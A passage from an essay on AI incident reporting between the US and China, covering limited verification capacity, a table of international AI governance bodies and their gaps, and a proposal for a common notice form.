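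Even a perfect test would show only how the model behaves now, not what it did during the incident or who had instructed it.

### Who could ask the questions

Neither government is well prepared to check its own companies' reports, let alone a rival's. In October, Lee and Hedlin argued in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither country's companies were supplying the information the new channel would need. The main US testing center has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of the essay, adds that many of China's best technical experts work at institutes that have no authority to demand access to advanced models or inspect a company's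 internal logs.

International bodies could help to write common definitions, but none of the main ones brings together everyone who would have to use them.

| Body or process | What it has produced | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists, including a 2024 call for incident reporting and emergency plans | Governments, which the statements do not bind |
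| Singapore Consensus (2025) | Research priorities drawn up by scientists from several countries, including the US and China | Governments as signatories |
| International network of government AI institutes | Joint tests of models | China, which was not among the founding members in 2024 |
| United Nations | A scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance | Companies as members, and the support of a US administration that opposes global governance of AI |
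| World AI Cooperation Organization | A founding agreement, signed in July 2026 | The United States |

The scientists' dialogues have addressed incidents most directly. Bucknall and colleagues note that participants also named verification as a good subject for joint research. Scientists can draft a form or test a logging method before their governments are ready to sign an agreement. Kimmel cites a count of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries, so the experts already have places to meet.

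The World AI Cooperation Organization is the newest of these bodies. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai, with Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among its 29 founders. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, adds Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) presents the organization as an answer to the "call of the Global South". China promised to work with others to align governance rules and technical standards, and separately offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Neither the ministry nor Xinhua mentioned incident reporting.

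Many of the founders probably need training and access to AI more urgently than a warning system for frontier models. But agents can break into their networks too, and the founders are not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing. The government institutes' network and the Shanghai organization could adopt the same short form for notices without either joining the other. A government that belonged to only one could then at least understand a warning from a member of the other.
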